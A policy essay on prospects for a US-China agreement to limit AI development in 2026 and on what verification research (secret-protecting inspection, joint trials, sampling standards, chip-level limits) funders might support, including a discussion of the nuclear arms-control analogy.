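American and Chinese leaders now regularly discuss AI's risks, but neither government is publicly seeking a limit on its development. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no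 major breakthroughs.

*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) notes that both presidents had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow development. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

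The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and wanted it to remain under human control. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would be a more direct rejection of international rules.

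Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because the difference between a weapon that waits for human approval and one that does not may be a software setting. Governments have made unverified promises before when they had little to lose, and neither president seems to be giving up much.

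Public statements are weaker evidence of what governments want than actions that require some sacrifice. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American attitude to MIRVs in 1970 was similar. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new restrictions could strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

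Interest in an agreement is greater in Congress. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Voters may support them, since 64 per cent of Americans in a poll quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) thought AI was developing too fast.

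The new Congress can hold hearings and fund verification research through spending bills. But it cannot make the president negotiate seriously, and 67 senators would have to approve a treaty. When the Senate pressed Nixon over MIRVs, he responded with an offer that was probably meant to fail.

An opening does not look close on this evidence. The best reason to give it more than a very small chance is that governments have changed course quickly before, and the two presidents now have a channel through which they could start.

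### What to pay for

No reliable public figure appears to exist for total spending on AI verification research. The people who publish on it work at universities, at research organisations such as RAND, and at government laboratories such as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, where Fujimoto and Benz work. Al Ramiah and colleagues mostly list themselves as independent. These affiliations don't show who pays for the work or how much.

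The historical record most clearly supports developing verification methods that protect the host's secrets. Many hosts refused inspections because inspectors might see things unrelated to the agreement. For AI, researchers would need to find ways to check a training run without revealing the model, and test those methods against people trying to steal the model.

Joint trials also have a good record. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 made both sides more confident about monitoring nuclear tests. The United States and China could begin with a trial at a data centre that holds nothing secret, which would be cheap and would show whether each side's experts accept the other's equipment. But joint work might expose each side's sensitive information. Hatz cites a study by Ding of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust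 for this reason.

Researchers could also help governments agree on a standard of proof before there is a dispute. Suppose monitors check 300 randomly chosen records from a data centre and find nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the records were false, the chance of finding none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Two governments could decide in advance whether that was good enough, and what they would do if one record failed. Opponents could still ask for more later, but it would be easier to see that they had changed the standard.

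Al Ramiah and colleagues instead prioritize hardware that would prevent a forbidden training run, for example through limits built into the chips. This would reduce the need to catch violations afterwards, but a government might refuse to install chips that it feared a rival could switch off. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help define and reduce the dangers of military AI systems. They point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, while methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Counting chips and computing operations avoids this problem but does not show what a model can do.

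Lamberth and Scharre put more weight on the rule itself. They find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join. This suggests that research on which limits would be simple and clear could be as useful as research on sensors. They also recommend that rivals talk regularly about how they would use AI in war, which requires no new technology.

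### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Some scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, and Hatz lists their main reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while people use AI throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. It is also developing quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Many of the scholars she reviews, including some who use the analogy, doubt that governments could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency.

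Even researchers who want to control chips the way governments control uranium see limits to the comparison. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so monitoring large training runs would do little to control the model after its release.

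Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which approaches are unlikely to work for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

The critics are right that nuclear monitoring methods will often not transfer to AI, but their objections are weaker against lessons about how governments behave. Officials feared inspectors at chemical plants and Iraqi palaces as well as at missile sites, so there is little reason to expect them to fear inspectors less at data centres. Past lead times are a less certain guide. Private companies may develop some of the necessary security technology for their own customers, which would make it ready sooner, but AI may change so quickly that a method is out of date by the time it works. Funders could reduce that risk by favouring work that would still be useful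 if training methods changed, such as tamper-proof seals and ways for two rivals to check a computation together.
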